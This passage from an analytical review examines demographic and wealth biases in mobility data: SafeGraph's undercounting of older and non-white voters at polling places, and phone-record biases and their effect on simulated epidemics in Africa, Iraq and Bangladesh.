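SafeGraph's data showed a sharp rise in visits to polling places on election day. Across polling places, the number of extra visits had a rank correlation of 0.383 with turnout, so the count is a poor guide to turnout at any one of them. Where SafeGraph recorded 20 extra devices, the number of voters ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300.

Coverage was also very low. The regression results of Coston and colleagues imply about 1.6 recorded devices per 100 voters at a typical polling place, but Li and colleagues found that the panel's devices amounted to 7.2% of the US population in 2018. If voters were in the panel at the same rate as everyone else, more than three-quarters of polling-place visits by voters in the panel went unrecorded. There are several likely reasons. SafeGraph's documentation says that a visit had to last at least four minutes to count, phones report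 their position irregularly, and the software sometimes assigned a visit to the building next door. Coverage in this audit therefore reflects data generation bias as well as access bias.

Coverage had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 and −0.11 with the share who were non-white. Both correlations are weak, but the placebo test suggests they are real. Both were lower on election day than on any of the other 40 weekdays, which gives each a p-value of 1/41, or about 0.024, the smallest possible with 41 days. When the researchers analysed age and race together, one other day matched election day on race, which raised the p-value for race to 0.049. Other ways of estimating ordinary traffic barely changed the correlations.

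In the joint analysis, after allowing for race, a polling place with 10 percentage points more voters over 65 had about 0.35 fewer devices per 100 voters, equal to a fifth of the typical level. A polling place with 10 points more non-white voters had about 0.12 fewer. The estimated effect of age was a quarter larger than in an analysis that ignored race, because non-white voters tended to be younger. SafeGraph's separate comparisons could not reveal this offsetting pattern.

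Coverage was lowest where voters were both older and more often non-white. The effects of age and race appear to be additive, since a test for an interaction between them found nothing distinguishable from zero. Together they accounted for only 4% of the variation in coverage, but much of the remainder is probably noise, because a typical polling place had around 15 devices beyond its ordinary traffic, and estimates of that traffic were commonly off by about five.

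### Sharing out supplies by device count

Weak correlations across hundreds of places can still produce a large error in a budget. Coston and colleagues imagined an agency that distributes supplies such as masks in proportion to SafeGraph's visit counts, and compared that allocation with one based on actual turnout. They divided the polling places into four groups, splitting them at the median share of voters over 65 and at the median share of non-white voters.

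| Polling places | Share by device count | Share by turnout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

(The last column comes from unrounded shares.) Of 100,000 masks, the older, more non-white places would receive 13,000 instead of the 21,000 that turnout implies. The younger, whiter places would receive 33,000 instead of 25,000, gaining about as many as the first group lost. The differences for the other two groups are within the margin of error.

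Relative coverage, which is each group's share of devices divided by its share of voters, was about twice as high at the younger, whiter polling places as at the older, more non-white ones. Stanford HAI's news article *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021) gives the ratio as more than four. Comparing only the most extreme polling places might produce a ratio that high, but it would be based on far fewer polling places.

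The group names exaggerate the contrast between the places. About a quarter of all the voters were over 65, so at many of the "older" polling places most voters were younger than that. The table also uses turnout as the standard for a fair allocation of supplies. An agency trying to prevent deaths might want to give older people more than their proportional share, and the shortfall measured against that target would be larger. The exercise is hypothetical, and the audit did not examine any agency's actual decisions.

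A second exercise is less convincing. The researchers tested how well SafeGraph's ranking of places by traffic would guide the siting of mobile testing centres. They ran a regression that predicted each place's turnout rank from its SafeGraph rank and its voters' age and race, and concluded that each additional percentage point of voters over 65 lowered a place by about five positions. But SafeGraph's rank is such a noisy indicator of turnout that any other variable correlated with turnout will help predict it. Age was one such variable, since the older half of the polling places had only about 39% of the voters. Age would therefore have mattered in this regression even if SafeGraph had covered everyone equally.

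### What else could explain the gap

The ecological inference problem applies here too, because the audit compares places rather than individual voters. Older voters may be undercounted because they live in areas with poor reception. The fitted line may partly reflect an influence of this kind, since it predicts fewer than zero devices at a polling place where everyone is over 65. The age of individual voters could not explain so steep a slope even if SafeGraph recorded no older voters at all, although the margin of error allows for a gentler one. The distinction matters a great deal to an analyst who wants to give older people's records more weight, but hardly at all to an agency deciding where to send masks, because the place is undercounted either way.

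Differences in smartphone ownership are an obvious explanation for the age gap. Coston and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 53% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 96% of those under 30. But ownership can explain little of the gap by race, since the same survey found rates of 82% among white, 80% among Latino and 79% among Black Americans. Differences in which apps people use, whether they are willing to share their location, or where they vote are more likely causes. The audit could not separate these causes, partly because SafeGraph did not disclose which apps supplied its data.

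The placebo test cannot detect a distortion that occurs only on election day. Suppose a church hall cancels its usual lunch club to make room for voting. If the club accounts for 10 devices on the adjacent days and 25 voters' devices appear on election day, the subtraction leaves 15, and the estimated coverage is 40% too low. If halls with older voters cancelled their activities more often, the audit would show an age gap where none existed. Queues could have a similar effect, because a voter who left within four minutes did not count as a visitor. The researchers consider election-day distortions unlikely but acknowledge that they cannot test for them.

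The result would not extend from voters to the whole population if older people left their phones at home when they went to vote but carried them at other times, or if older non-voters were heavier phone users than older voters. Coston and colleagues consider both unlikely. They suggest that the gap could well be larger in the general population, since voters are older and whiter than the population as a whole.

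The election date is a bigger problem for anyone applying the figures to the pandemic, because the audit describes the panel in November 2018 and its make-up had changed by 2020. In Li and colleagues' median state, the estimated share of people over 65 went from 1.0% too low in 2018 to 1.9% too high in 2020, while the estimated share of Black residents went from too high to 4.6% too low. These estimates rely on area labels, but they suggest that the 37% shortfall might not have held in 2020.

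Coston and colleagues proposed weighting visits by age and race but did not test a correction. Such weights require the age and race of each place's visitors, which analysts seldom know. SafeGraph recommended scaling visits up by the population of the visitors' home block groups, which does not correct for differences between people in the same block group. A company spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal*, in response to the audit, that SafeGraph gave researchers tools to adjust for bias (Bhattacharyya, 2021). Daniel Ho, one of the auditors, agreed with adjusting the data rather than ignoring them.

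### Later audits

Two later studies seem to contradict the North Carolina result, but both relied on area-based labels. They would therefore miss the under-recording of older or non-white people within their own neighbourhoods, which the voter comparison would detect. A 2021 study of health-care visits in the same state found that SafeGraph's sampling was balanced across demographic groups. Li and colleagues found mostly small biases nationwide and estimated that Black residents were over-represented in 2018, the opposite of the polling-place result.

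The Stanford Future Bay lesson shows how little some of these tests can rule out. It compared coverage with the share of older residents across more than 4,700 block groups in the San Francisco area and found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.21). Average coverage was about 6.7%, and the estimated difference between a block group with no older residents and one with only older residents was 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the difference could be as large as about 3 points, so the result is compatible with older people being covered at only half the rate of everyone else.

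Comparisons with other records of actual visits or trips tend to find discrepancies, though of different kinds. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Mobility Patterns*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared SafeGraph's flows between New York neighbourhoods with taxi and ride-hailing records, and concluded that SafeGraph underestimated trips in areas where people mostly walk. Taxi records are also a skewed benchmark, since they leave out everyone who walks, drives or takes the subway. Jiang and colleagues also describe a study of national park visitors in which mobile data and traditional surveys disagreed about education and income. Neither comparison repeats the audit based on voter records or tests its finding on age and race.

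### Whether auditors can still get the data

Repeating the audit would take a lot of manual work because polling places change between elections, no national database tracks them, and jurisdictions name their precincts differently. Li and colleagues suggest high schools with known enrolment as another benchmark, although the North Carolina researchers found school traffic especially hard to interpret.

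Access to the data has also become more restricted. SafeGraph ended its free pandemic releases and in September 2022 moved academic access to Dewey, a platform to which universities subscribe (SafeGraph, 2022). Two months later the data company Advan bought the visit-count business (Advan Research, *Advan Acquires SafeGraph’s Patterns Business*, 2022). Researchers at subscribing universities can still obtain Advan's counts, but the University of Georgia's Terry College lists them as starting in 2019, so researchers can use them to test later elections but not to check the original result. The licence terms described in *Get Access to Dewey Data*, from the University of Michigan's Population Studies Center, also restrict use to academic research, which excludes a city that wants to audit the data before relying on them.

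Even with full access to the counts, an auditor would not learn which apps they came from. In a June 2022 letter to the US Senate, SafeGraph (2022) said it bought its data from aggregators, firms that pool location records from many sources, and collected none directly from apps.

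## Phone records, wealth and simulated epidemics in Sierra Leone, Congo and Iraq

Few people in the poorest countries own the smartphones that supply GPS panels, so health researchers there work mostly with call detail records. Ownership of ordinary phones is also unequal, and the best-known evidence that this does little harm comes from Kenya. *Heterogeneous Mobile Phone Ownership and Usage Patterns in Kenya* (Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues, 2012) analysed a 2009 survey of 32,748 people. About 85% used a phone, but only 44% owned one, and ownership ranged from 9% in Marsabit, in the thinly populated north, to 84% in Nairobi. Owners' average income was more than two and a half times that of people who borrowed a phone or used none. But even in the lowest income bracket 20% owned a phone, so the researchers reasoned that phone records might be skewed but would not miss whole sections of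 society, and that an analyst might be able to adjust for the skew.

In 2013 the same team tested how much the skew mattered. They had a year of records from nearly 15 million subscribers, and regional survey figures for income, phone ownership and spending on airtime (calls and texts). Because both sources included airtime spending, the team could use it to relate subscribers' movements to incomes in each region. They concluded that mobility estimates were "surprisingly robust" to unequal ownership. This applied to the routes people took and the relative volume of travel between places. Phone owners could still travel more overall than everyone else, as *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* acknowledged when it relied on the Kenyan result for a model of Bangladesh. *Census-derived migration data as a tool for informing malaria elimination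 policy* cited similar evidence from Haiti, where movements in call records had closely matched those in a household survey.

A field study in Namibia was much less reassuring. For *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare*, Blake, Hazel and colleagues (2023) interviewed 159 adults at two desert settlements in 2015 and 2016, most of them semi-nomadic Himba herders. Of the 132 who said whether they owned a phone, 41 did (48% of the men and 16% of the women). These 132 people reported 511 visits to places, including their home settlements, and phone data would have missed 377 (74%) of the visits. People without a phone made 325 of the missed visits, and phone owners made the other 52, to places with no reception or probably none.

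Phone owners also travelled more. They reported 3.5 destinations in the previous year, compared with 2.6 for non-owners, so an average based on owners alone would be about a fifth too high. They also needed less time to reach a health centre, 3.8 hours compared with 5.7. The settlements are typical of the places where a health agency most needs to know how people move, though they are unusual for Namibia, where about 95% of people in towns owned a phone in 2013.

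### Who makes the recorded trips

While the studies in Kenya and Namibia dealt with access bias, Schlosser and colleagues looked at data generation bias among people who have phones. One operator each in Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iraq gave them counts of trips between districts. The data cover eight months of 2015 in Sierra Leone, two separate weeks around the end of 2019 in Congo, and May 2014 in Iraq. Before adding up the trips, each operator ranked its users by airtime spending and split them into five equal groups. None of the countries had unlimited calling plans at the time, so heavier use cost more.

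In Sierra Leone, the five groups, from the lowest spenders to the highest, made 4%, 7%, 12%, 22% and 54% of all recorded trips. The top fifth made 589 million recorded trips and the bottom fifth 47 million. The top fifth made 58% of recorded trips in Congo and 50% in Iraq, while the bottom fifth made less than 4% in both countries.

The way the operators counted trips makes these figures less surprising. In Sierra Leone and Congo, they counted every pair of consecutive calls or texts as a trip. A phone that connects to towers A, A, B and C has three trips (A to A, A to B and B to C), although its owner moved only twice. Someone who makes 100 calls has 99 trips even if she never leaves the house. A group's trip total is therefore close to its total number of calls and texts. The groups are defined by spending on calls and texts, which the operator in Congo estimated from call minutes and texts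 because it had no payment data to match to its call records. The top-spending group was thus almost bound to have the most trips.

Chance variation in phone use could produce a similar split. If the number of calls per person followed an exponential distribution, a standard model of uneven quantities, the top fifth of callers would make 52% of the calls and the bottom fifth 2%, whether or not heavy callers were rich. A minority of users dominates the data regardless of their income, but the claim that this minority is wealthy depends on airtime spending as a measure of wealth.

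Schlosser and colleagues defend that measure by citing earlier research in which airtime spending correlated well with wealth and food security. The Kenyan survey suggests a weaker link. Among phone owners, income accounted for 36% of the variation in airtime spending, and poorer people spent a larger share of their income on it.

The cost of calls probably still reduces what operators record about poorer people. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024) notes that pay-as-you-go subscriptions remain popular in lower-income countries. According to *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*, Ugandans who are short of money often prepay and use their phones intermittently. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling*, a study of Zambia, adds that phone owners who can't afford calls may use WhatsApp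 instead and disappear from call records.

### Different travel networks

The imbalance matters because the groups' recorded trips also followed different patterns. In Sierra Leone, the highest spenders' trips connected 21% of possible district pairs, compared with 5.9% for the lowest spenders. The gap was also wide in Iraq (62% and 39%) but narrow in Congo (13% and 11%). In all three countries, higher spenders had relatively more long-distance connections.

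The researchers also calculated the Shannon entropy of each district,

H_i = −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij

where p_ij is the share of trips from district i that go to district j. Entropy is 0 if everyone goes to the same place, and it rises as trips spread over more destinations. It was higher for high spenders in Sierra Leone and Iraq but lower for them in Congo, so the effect of wealth on travel was not the same everywhere.

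Some of these differences may come from the number of records. Two districts count as connected once the data contain a trip between them, and a rare route is more likely to appear among 589 million trips than among 47 million. Schlosser and colleagues checked for this by resampling the data so that every group had the same number of trips, and the differences in entropy remained. But they drew the extra trips for the lowest spenders from routes already on record, so no new routes could appear. Sampling 47 million of the highest spenders' trips would have been a stricter test.

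### Correcting the flows

The correction starts by giving each of the five groups the same number of trips. If N is the total number of recorded trips, the researchers draw N/5 trips at random for each group q:

F′(q) ~ Multinomial(N/5, p(q)), where p_ij(q) = F_ij(q) / N(q)

F_ij(q) is the group's recorded flow from district i to district j, and N(q) is the group's total flow, so each route keeps its share of the group's trips on average. In Sierra Leone, resampling gives every group 217 million trips, which multiplies the lowest spenders' flows by 4.6 and reduces the highest spenders' to 37%. The overall resampled flow, F′_ij, is the sum of the five groups' resampled flows.

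Multiplying the flows by those factors would give the same result on average. The researchers preferred random draws because a smaller real sample would miss some rare routes, while multiplication keeps every route. But any route on which someone was recorded is real, so dropping it makes the network less accurate. The corrected networks for Congo and Iraq have 18% and 17% fewer connections than the originals, even though they include more districts.

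Equal draws also assume that rich and poor people travel equally often. Schlosser and colleagues support this with travel surveys from Colombian cities, in which poor people travelled as far as wealthier ones, and a French study that found no link between travel distance and socioeconomic status. Both concern distance, not the number of trips, and neither comes from a country like Sierra Leone. The correction can still help if the assumption is inexact. For Sierra Leone's richest fifth, a 20% share of trips is closer to the truth than 54% unless they make more than 37% of all trips, which would be over twice as many per person as everyone else.

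The researchers then correct for access bias by dividing each flow by the coverage of the district where it starts:

F″_ij = F′_ij / c_i, where c_i = U_i / P_i

U_i is the number of the operator's users in the district and P_i is the number of residents. A district with 20% coverage has its outgoing flows multiplied by five. In some districts the operator appeared to have more users than there were residents, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Schlosser and colleagues report that, after this step, a population estimate based on trip counts agreed much better with the census figures. This is weak evidence that the step works, because dividing by c_i multiplies each district's trips by its census population, which itself pushes the estimate towards the census figures.

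Districts with no users need another method, since there is nothing to divide. They make up 42.5% of Sierra Leone's districts and hold 21% of its population. The researchers estimate their flows with a gravity model,

G_ij = P_i^α × P_j^β / r_ij^γ

where r_ij is the distance between the two districts. They fit α, β and γ to the trips of the lowest-spending fifth, on the assumption that people in areas without coverage are poor and travel like the operator's poorest customers. Nobody has data from those areas to test this. Adding every flow that the formula predicts would have connected 92% of the pairs of districts in Sierra Leone, so the researchers kept only the largest flows, enough to leave the network about as dense as it was before this step.

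The fitted values depend heavily on how the data are processed. With Sierra Leone's original flows, γ was 1.78, so doubling the distance between two districts would cut the predicted flow by 71%. With the resampled and rescaled flows, γ was 1.01, and the same doubling would cut it by half.

### The simulated epidemics

Schlosser and colleagues ran the same simulated epidemic on the original and the corrected networks. In their metapopulation model, everyone has a home district and a work district, which can be the same, and spends equal time in each. The basic reproduction number R0, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, was 2.5, and infections lasted six days on average. These values roughly match the early form of the virus that causes COVID-19. Each run began with 100 infected people in one district, and the disease counted as having reached another district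 once 0.1% of that district's residents had it. The researchers simulated ten epidemics starting in each district in the original data.

The simulated disease arrived 6 days (11%) earlier on average on Sierra Leone's corrected network than on the original one, and up to 16 days earlier in some districts. The districts with earlier arrivals were often remote and thinly populated, so an agency relying on the raw data would have overestimated how long some of them had to prepare. The national epidemic curves changed much less than the district ones, so a check of national totals could miss the problem.

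The effects were smaller in Congo and negligible in Iraq, although the imbalance between spending groups was similar in all three countries.

| | Sierra Leone | Congo | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips from the highest-spending fifth | 54% | 58% | 50% |
| Population living in districts with no data | 21.0% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| What counted as a trip | Each pair of consecutive calls or texts | Each pair of consecutive calls or texts | From home to the place of each call or text |
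| Average change in arrival time | 6 days earlier | 2.7 days earlier | 0.3 days later |

The change in arrival time is more closely related to the population without data than to the imbalance between rich and poor users. Much of the effect in Sierra Leone may therefore come from the gravity model, which supplied travel estimates for 65 districts that the original simulation left out. The published results compare only the original network with the fully corrected one, so the contribution of each step can't be determined from them.

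Dividing by coverage probably contributed little. The simulation does not use the number of trips directly. It converts the flows out of each district into shares, and the coverage rate cancels:

(F′_ij / c_i) / Σ_j (F′_ij / c_i) = F′_ij / Σ_j F′_ij

If rescaling for coverage doubles every flow out of a district, the proportion of residents who commute to each destination stays the same. The rescaling can still matter indirectly, because it changes the size of the recorded flows relative to those added from the gravity model.

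Another possible explanation is the way the operators counted trips. Suppose two people travel from district A to district B and return the same day. One makes five calls in A, five in B and one more after returning to A. Her eleven calls produce ten recorded trips, of which two, or 20%, cross the boundary. The other makes one call at each stage, so both of his recorded trips cross it. The simulation uses these percentages as the share of residents who commute, even though the two people travelled identically. Giving more weight to people who call less would then make the population look more mobile and make the simulated disease spread faster.

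In Iraq, each call counted as a trip from home, so the share of trips that cross a boundary depends on where people call from, not how often they call. Arrival times there hardly changed. Some of the earlier arrivals may therefore come from the counting rule, although the three countries differ in many other ways. This would also explain why the epidemic arrived earlier when lower spenders were given more weight, even though they had fewer long-distance connections.

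### Checking the correction without true flows

Schlosser and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the correction improves the data, because no dataset records everyone's true movements at the scale needed. They argue that comparing the result with another digital source would not show this either, since that source would also miss trips and have similar biases. They defend their method as a reasonable step based on how the biases arise, and suggest using the corrected network as one scenario among several.

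That is a sensible way to use it, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's statement that biased data misestimate the speed and severity of an epidemic. The simulations show that the result is sensitive to the correction, but not which of the two networks is closer to the truth. Modellers could partly check this without a complete record of movement. A household survey could measure whether high spenders really travel more often, which would replace the assumption of equal trips with an estimate. Modellers could also test whether the corrected network better predicts the order in which a past outbreak reached each district.

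### Why the Kenyan result looked different

The covariance formula helps to explain how unequal ownership could matter little in Kenya while unequal phone use had a large effect elsewhere. If r is the correlation between how intensively people are recorded (π) and the behaviour of interest (y), the formula becomes

bias = r × (SD(π) / mean(π)) × SD(y)

where SD is the standard deviation. The Kenyan records gave each subscriber one location a day, usually from the tower that handled most of that day's calls. Extra calls added little, so π was roughly 1 for phone owners and 0 for everyone else. With 44% ownership, the standard deviation of π is 1.13 times its mean. Across Sierra Leone's five spending groups the ratio is about 0.91. Recording was therefore at least as uneven in Kenya, and any difference in bias has to come from r.

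Suppose that recording and travel are related only through wealth, and that wealth has a correlation of 0.3 with travel in both countries. In the Kenyan survey, income had a correlation of 0.179 with phone ownership, so r is about 0.05 and the bias is 0.06 standard deviations of y. In Sierra Leone, the correlation between a group's spending rank and its number of trips was 0.90. If spending rank were a perfect measure of wealth, r would be 0.27 and the bias would be 0.24 standard deviations, four times as large. If spending reflects wealth only as closely as it did in Kenya, the bias is about 0.15, still more than twice the Kenyan figure.

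The two findings are therefore compatible. The Kenyan data could reveal access bias but were poorly suited to showing data generation bias, because a subscriber who made 50 calls a day counted about as much as one who made two. Using one location per person per day would remove much of the imbalance in other countries too, before any resampling, but it would not help with people who go several days between calls.

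Access bias may also be larger in other countries, or for other kinds of travel. In Kenya, phone ownership correlated much more strongly with education (0.479) than with income, so ownership would matter more wherever schooling influences travel. Evidence from other countries is mixed. *A Highly Granular Temporary Migration Dataset Derived From Mobile Phone Data* (2024) found that phone users in Senegal were not significantly wealthier than other people in the same locality, though they were more often men. *Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries* (Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre, 2025) compared phone users with non-users in household surveys. In Ghana, 51% of users had moved within the country at some point in their lives, against 35% of non-users. The figures were 51% and 38% in Haiti, and 43% and 40% in Congo.

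Hosner and colleagues estimated the bias in five measures of mobility in Ghana by subtracting the average among everyone surveyed from the average among phone users. The bias ranged from −1 to +18 percentage points across 16 regions and from −6 to +31 points across 177 districts. Some of the spread between districts is due to chance, since the survey had only about 170 respondents per district. The variation still matters for epidemic models. According to the influenza study of Bangladesh, overestimating travel would not change the relative times at which a disease reaches different places if the overestimate were the same everywhere, but in Ghana the bias differed substantially even between regions.

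## Different phone operators, different outbreak forecasts in Bangladesh

Epidemic modellers usually have call detail records from only one operator. Wealth-based resampling can rebalance the sample of that operator's customers, but it cannot add trips by people who use other operators. If the operator has few towers in a region, its records may show little travel there even when the roads are busy. To measure how much this matters, Chin, Johansson and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics*, ran the same simulated outbreak separately on records from three of the four operators in Bangladesh, on those records pooled, on smartphone data from Meta, and on a gravity model.

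### Three operators and Meta

The three operators have about 100 million subscriptions in a country of 169 million people, but some people may hold more than one. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* reports that 54% of Bangladeshis, or about 88 million people, subscribed to any mobile service in June 2017. Unless the number of subscribers rose sharply by 2020, when the operators collected these records, the 100 million total counts some people twice. Chin and colleagues expect little double counting because the operators cover different areas, but two of the three recorded travel across most of the country.

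As in the Kenyan records, each subscriber had one location a day, in this case one of 544 upazilas (sub-districts). A change of upazila from one day to the next counted as a trip, so calling more often in a day did not add trips. Meta's smartphone data are too coarse to compare by upazila, so the main comparison uses Bangladesh's 64 districts.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
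| Pairs of upazilas with recorded travel | 93% | about 10% | 78% | no data |
| People who stay in their district on an average day | 97% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| Where coverage is strongest | Most districts | Chittagong Hill Tracts, in the south | Mymensingh, in the north, and Khulna, in the south-west | Dhaka |

Operator 2 had by far the fewest connections between upazilas, but its customers travelled the most. Most of the pairs with no recorded travel involved upazilas with small populations, where the other operators also recorded little travel. At district level, Operator 2's data still connected every district. Meta's users were concentrated in richer and more urban districts, while Operator 1's subscriber numbers were less strongly related to income and urban development.

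Part of the difference between Meta and the operators comes from how they count trips. Meta compares each user's location in successive eight-hour windows, and the researchers averaged the day's three windows. Someone who moves to another district and stays there overnight changes location in only one window, so the average counts a third of a trip, while the operators' rule counts a whole trip. Meta's privacy threshold also removes many rural routes.

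### From travel records to a simulated outbreak

To build the metapopulation model's matrix of daily origin–destination flows, Chin and colleagues took the share of subscribers in each area who went to each destination and applied it to the area's whole population. If 400 of an operator's 20,000 subscribers in an area travel to Dhaka, and the area has 200,000 residents, the matrix records 4,000 people travelling to Dhaka. As in the Sierra Leone simulations, the fraction of residents who subscribe to an operator cancels out, so operators produce different matrices only if their customers travel differently or are too few for the rarer routes to appear in the data.

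The researchers then averaged the flows in the two directions so that no area would gradually empty. Inside each area, the disease spreads as if everyone mixes at random. An infected person becomes infectious after three days on average and remains so for five. The 65% of infected people who have symptoms do not travel. The others still travel but are half as infectious.

Each district-level outbreak began with 500 infected people in one of three places: Dhaka, the large southern city of Chittagong, or Panchagarh, a smaller, more isolated place in the north. The basic reproduction number R0 was 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 or 2. The researchers simulated each combination 1,000 times over 75 weeks, and ran a smaller set of simulations for upazilas.

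Two features of this design affect how fast the simulated outbreaks spread. The model's equations add travellers to the population of their destination and do not return them home. Such a rule was rejected in the influenza study because it would make outbreaks in different places too synchronous. The phone records also date from the first year of the pandemic, when people travelled less. Operator 1's customers used routes in similar proportions in 2017 and 2020 (a correlation of 0.73), but the simulations also depend on how many people stay put, which the pandemic may have increased.

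### Similar totals, different timing

The final size of the epidemic was similar with every source in the district-level simulations. This is close to a mathematical necessity. In a simple epidemic, the share of people z who are eventually infected satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

At an R0 of 1.3, the disease eventually infects 42% of the population, whether it arrives in the fifth week or the twenty-fifth. The travel data hardly affect this total as long as the disease reaches every district and has time to run its course. Agreement on the total is therefore no evidence that the data sources are interchangeable.

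The data sources produced very different forecasts of early spread. With Meta's data, an outbreak that began in Dhaka reached between 4 and 8 districts within 30 days, depending on R0. With operator 2's data and an R0 of 1.3 or more, it reached almost all 64 districts. The number of travellers explains much of this difference. In operator 2's data, an average of 14% of people leave their district each day, so about 70 of the 500 people infected at the start would leave on the first day. Only about five would leave at the 1% rate in Meta's data.

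For an outbreak that began in Dhaka, the three operators' data and the gravity model produced similar national curves. Meta's curve matched them for about 225 days and then fell behind. When the outbreak began in Chittagong with an R0 of 1.3, it peaked around day 314 with the operators' data, around day 331 with the gravity model, and even later with Meta's data.

The forecasts from the operators' data and the gravity model differed most for an outbreak starting in Panchagarh, because its course depended on how soon it reached Dhaka, which has links to every other district. In the gravity model, Panchagarh peaked on day 178 and Bandarban, at the other end of the country, on day 409. With operator 2's data, the districts peaked within five days of one another. A health agency using the gravity model would expect to have months to move staff and supplies from one district to the next, while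 one using operator 2's data would expect almost no time.

The choice of data source mattered less when R0 was high. In a simple model, the chance that one infected traveller starts a lasting outbreak is 1 − 1/R0, which is 17% at an R0 of 1.2 and 50% at 2. A source that records too few travellers therefore delays the spread more when R0 is low. The choice of source mattered more when the simulations used smaller areas. In the upazila simulations, some or all of the outbreaks based on operator 2's data died out without becoming national when R0 was 1.5 or lower, and operators 1 and 3 gave similar results only at 1.5 and 2.

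The treatment of routes with no recorded trips also distorts some of these results. To allow for small samples, Chin and colleagues drew each travel share from a probability distribution that gives even these routes some travel. For an empty route from a district with n users, the average share before rescaling is 0.5 / (n + 1). This is negligible with 10,000 users, but if a district has 100 users and 60 empty routes, the method assigns about 23% of its residents to those routes. The researchers say this step may have overestimated travel in some districts in Meta's data, and they use it to explain why outbreaks forecast from that data reached up to 28 districts in 30 days from remote Panchagarh but no more than 8 from Dhaka.

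### When a formula does better than sparse data

The gravity model used no travel data from Bangladesh. It relied on populations and distances, with parameter values taken from a study of sub-Saharan Africa. Chin and colleagues nevertheless found that, for outbreaks beginning in Dhaka or Chittagong, its forecasts were closer to the pooled benchmark than those based on Meta's data, and about as close as those based on data from operators 2 and 3. Fitting the model to the operators' records made little difference.

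The influenza study gives less support to gravity models. Its researchers fitted one to the travel of 60 million customers of a single Bangladeshi operator, and the simulated disease reached the country's seven divisions in almost the same order wherever it started. Across upazilas, the arrival dates had a correlation of 0.74 with those from the daily phone records, compared with 0.96 for a simple six-month average of the same records. The disease also spread too fast under the gravity model in that study, whereas in Chin and colleagues' simulations it spread more slowly than with the operators' data, especially to distant districts. A gravity model can replace very sparse data for forecasting the national curve, but it is poor at predicting which districts the disease will reach next.

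Deleting small flows does not always do as much damage as it may have done to Meta's data in Bangladesh. Gallotti, Maniscalco and colleagues compared seven kinds of mobility source in *Distorted insights from human mobility data*. Facebook's data for Italy had 926 links between provinces, while the census had 4,019. To isolate the effect of deletion, they removed progressively larger flows from another company's GPS data and simulated an epidemic each time. The simulated epidemic changed greatly in the United States but only marginally in Italy, probably because Italy is smaller. A privacy threshold that has little effect on simulations in one country should therefore be tested again in another.

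### A benchmark made from the same operators

Chin and colleagues treated the pooled records as the nearest available approximation to the truth, and concluded that sources with greater coverage performed better. Part of this result is arithmetic. Each operator counts in the pool in proportion to its subscribers. Operator 1 had about 64 million in 2017, and if it kept that number it supplied 64% of the pool. Let a be the share of its customers who take some route, and b the share among the other two operators' customers. The pooled share is then

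0.64a + 0.36b

The benchmark differs from a by 0.36 × |a − b| and from b by 0.64 × |a − b|. So Operator 1 is nearly twice as close to the benchmark as the other two operators combined, even if its customers are no more typical of Bangladeshis than theirs.

The pool still represents phone users better than any one operator's log, because it includes more of them. But comparing operator 1 with the pool can't establish how accurate operator 1 is. Comparing each operator with the pool of the other two would be fairer. The comparison between Meta and the gravity model avoids this problem because neither is in the pool, though the benchmark uses the operators' definition of a trip, not Meta's.

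Chin and colleagues also contradict themselves about operator 1. They list it with Meta and operator 2 as the sources that diverged most from the benchmark in timing, but then describe only Meta's slow spread and operator 2's fast one. In their measured comparison, operator 1 is closest to the benchmark for every R0 and every starting city. That comparison uses the root-mean-square difference in cases over all districts and days, so an outbreak that peaks at the wrong time scores badly. Forecasts from operator 1's data could still have mistimed first arrivals, because a late first case in a small district barely changes a measure that large districts dominate.

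### Checks against independent records

An older European study, *On the Use of Human Mobility Proxies for Modeling Epidemics* (Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues, 2014), compared phone records from 2006 and 2007 with a benchmark that did not come from phones, the official commuting figures for Portugal, Spain and France. Coverage was again uneven. It was up to three times the Portuguese average around Lisbon, and the Spanish sample missed many people in Galicia and the Basque Country, possibly because local operators were strong there.

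When the researchers scaled the phone data up to the full population, they got 5.3 million commuters between Portuguese municipalities, compared with 1.6 million in the census. For French districts, the figures were 18.8 million and 8.0 million. The method treated the two places where each user was most active as home and work, so it counted nearly everyone as a commuter. As a result, simulated influenza spread too fast. But after the researchers corrected for how much earlier it arrived on average, the arrival times agreed well with those from the census.

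The likely routes of infection agreed less well. For outbreaks that began in remote places, fewer than 40% of the links found in either the census or the phone simulations appeared in both. Setting the number of commuters from each area to the census figure reduced the head start but did not remove it. The census comparison supports the finding from Bangladesh that outbreaks starting in remote places are the hardest to forecast, and it does not rely on a benchmark built from phone records.

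In *Mobility data resolution needed to inform predictive models of spatial epidemic spread*, Pullano, Bansal and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of a disease using the records of 9.5 million phone users in Senegal, changing only the definition of a trip. When they linked the places of consecutive calls, as the operators in Sierra Leone and Congo had done, the disease took up to 410 days to reach some municipalities. When they linked each person's home to the place they visited most, it took no more than 250 days.

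They then compared the simulated order of arrival with the order in which COVID-19 reached Senegal's departments in 2020. At an R0 of 1.5, the rank correlation was 0.24 for consecutive calls and 0.77 for the simpler rule. So two teams with the same operator's records could produce very different forecasts, and the more detailed method matched the actual order less closely. Bangladesh lacks good enough case data for such a test. The influenza study had 890 confirmed cases from 12 hospitals in 2017, too few to determine which travel data best matched the actual spread.

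### When combining sources helps

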